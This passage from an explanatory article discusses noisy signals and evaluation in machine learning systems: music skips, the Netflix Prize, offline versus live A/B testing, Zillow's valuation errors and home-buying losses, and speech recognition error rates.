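The evidence for music comes from listening records rather than tests of buttons. Pandora, an American music service, lets listeners skip a song or give it a thumbs up or down. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trained models on all three signals and compared the lists of numbers the models learned for each signal. A skip was much closer to a thumbs down (a similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction) than to a thumbs up (0.16). Treating a skip as dislike is a reasonable approximation, but a listener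 may also skip a song they like because they have heard it enough.

Plays are harder to interpret when the service chooses the next song. *Project Qualia* (2026) notes that its Last.fm records don't separate songs a listener picked from songs an app queued automatically. A model trained on these records may partly learn the choices of an earlier recommender. The records have no field for the source of a play, so nobody can use them to estimate how many plays were queued automatically.

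### Why Netflix left out the winning system

Netflix put two algorithms from its prize contest into service, according to a 2012 company post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. Together they had an RMSE of 0.88, about three quarters of the way from Netflix's original score to the winner's. They needed extra work because their designers had built them for 100 million ratings, and Netflix had more than 5 billion. They also couldn't adapt as members added ratings.

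The winning system combined hundreds of models. FlowingData (2012) quotes Netflix as saying that it tested some of the new methods on past data, and that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. The final improvement over the two simpler algorithms was about 0.02 stars. Techdirt reports that Netflix's business and the way customers used it had changed in the meantime.

Inconsistent ratings played at most an indirect part in this decision. They limited how much more accuracy Netflix could gain, but the reasons it gave were cost and a change in what it needed to recommend.

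### When offline gains reach real users

In a live test, or A/B test, a company shows different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a two-week test in 2024 at OTTO, a German online shop, covering about 26.5 million impressions. Five groups used the same model, with different settings for how much it emphasized predicting clicks versus predicting orders.

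A 1% increase in Recall@20 was associated with 0.9% more clicks per impression and 0.2% fewer orders per click, or about 0.7% more orders per impression (1.009 × 0.998 ≈ 1.007). Offline accuracy predicted orders well among settings of a single model, but it might not do so across unrelated algorithms.

Other companies have had mixed results. According to The Morning Paper's *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019), the first neural network Airbnb deployed made no difference to bookings, though later versions improved both the offline score and bookings. One lesson from Booking.com, reported in The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), is that a model's performance differs from its value to the business. Elahi and Zirak (2024), who describe a service running on about 70 Iranian websites in *Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content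 Based Recommender Systems*, cite earlier work by Rossetti and colleagues in which offline scores often failed to predict live performance.

A live test can pick the wrong system too. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that this can happen more often than with offline evaluation. Suppose two systems have true click rates of 5.0% and 5.1%, and 100,000 people try each, with one recommendation per person. The difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 0.1 points, so the worse system scores higher about 15% of the time. Offline, both systems are tested on the same records, so they share much of their random error, as the Netflix Prize teams did. If the errors were the same size as in the live test but had a correlation of 0.8, the worse system would score higher only about 1% of the time.

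That advantage disappears if the offline score measures the wrong thing, because measuring past clicks more precisely can't show how people would respond to items they never saw. Checking the score requires a live test on a working service with many users, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes such tests as largely inaccessible to academic researchers.

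### What is a house worth?

Zillow, an American property website, publishes automatic estimates of what homes would sell for. Firks's *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* quotes the company's figures from August 2026. The median error was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for other homes. On a $400,000 house, that is about $7,100 and $28,800, and half of the estimates in each group are further off. A table Zillow published in July 2025, when the medians were 1.83% and 7.01%, shows how the errors were spread.

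| | Listed for sale | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 84% | 39% |
| Within 10% | 95% | 63% |
| Within 20% | 99% | 83% |

Some of this error comes from noise in the inputs. Public records can be out of date, and an extension that the owner never reported doesn't count towards the estimate. But the large gap between the columns probably has another cause. Once a home is for sale, the model can use the listing, which Zillow describes as a valuable signal of the final price. The listing reflects what the seller and agent know about the house, which the records may lack even when they are correct.

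Accuracy also varies by place. For unlisted homes, the median error was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh. Zillow attributes such differences to the amount of data available, but houses that differ more from their neighbours would also be harder to value. The published figures don't separate these causes from each other or from chance differences in who bids.

### When Zillow bought the houses itself

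Zillow also bought homes to resell, but announced in November 2021 that it would close that business. In this kind of business, random valuation errors can lead to a consistent loss because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high.

Suppose a company wants to buy 100 houses, each worth $400,000. It values half of them at $380,000 and half at $420,000, and offers those amounts. Its average valuation is right, but if owners know what their houses are worth and accept only good offers, the company buys the 50 overvalued houses and loses $20,000 on each. Cleaner records would reduce this loss. Lower offers would too, but the company would buy fewer houses.

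A falling market can cause losses even when every record is accurate. Suppose the company pays the correct price for 1,000 houses, and prices are 3% lower by the time it sells. It loses $12,000 per house, or $12 million in total. If sellers didn't select among the offers, independent valuation errors of $20,000 would largely cancel over that many houses, leaving an average error of typically about $630 per house. But a change in the market affects all the houses at once, so buying more of them doesn't reduce the risk.

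Zillow's own explanation was mainly of the second kind, that house prices had been much less predictable than it expected. It wrote down about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. The size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow chose to buy, which was about three times as many as it sold that quarter. It's unclear from these facts how much faulty property data contributed. The error rates on Zillow's website don't show this either, because they compare an estimate with a current sale, while a reseller needs to forecast a price some months ahead.

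### Noise that people can hear

In speech recognition, noise can be actual sound, such as traffic or other voices. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system transcribes "turn on the kitchen light" as "turn on the chicken light", the rate is 20%.

Comparing two recordings of the same speech isolates the effect of sound quality. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech recognition system in 2022, it reported a word error rate of 16.9% on meetings recorded through headsets and 36.4% on meetings from the same collection recorded by a distant microphone. Distance, echo and overlapping voices therefore roughly doubled the errors. The rate was 2.7% on clear readings of audiobooks, so conversation was much harder to transcribe than reading aloud, even with a good microphone. Newer systems may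 do better on all three kinds of recording.

Speech recognition can also make more errors for some speakers because its training data lacks speech like theirs, and a quieter room would not fix that. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews in the US, and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so different wording didn't explain it. The researchers traced the gap to the part of each system that interprets sounds, and recommended training on more varied speech.

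### What outsiders can't see

Suppose the aunt rejects cartoon songs and still gets three of them in her next twenty recommendations. She can't tell from the list alone whether noise is the cause. It may be, if her nephew played more cartoon songs on a tablet that uses her account. But two other explanations don't involve noise. She may have let a few of the songs play to the end, and the service counted that as renewed interest. Or the service may have correctly predicted that she would leave cartoon songs playing longer than jazz, and chosen them for that reason.

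The third possibility is the hardest to test from outside. Mozilla suggested that YouTube prioritizes watch time over satisfaction, but its experiment measured only the recommendations. As MIT Technology Review points out, nobody outside YouTube really knows how the system chooses them.

People may also act differently because they expect the service to learn from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with 657 people, in which some were told that their listening would shape their own recommendations and others that it would show what the general population liked. The paper reports that users adapt their behaviour to influence their later recommendations. Someone might therefore skip a song they are enjoying to avoid being played more like it.

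Test accounts avoid this problem because software decides what they watch, but they have no tastes for a feed to satisfy. Volunteers do, though their tastes may change during the study. A service could ask a sample of its users what they wanted, then compare their answers with its logs and the goal it set for the model. Outside researchers can ask users the same question, but they rarely see the logs or the goal.
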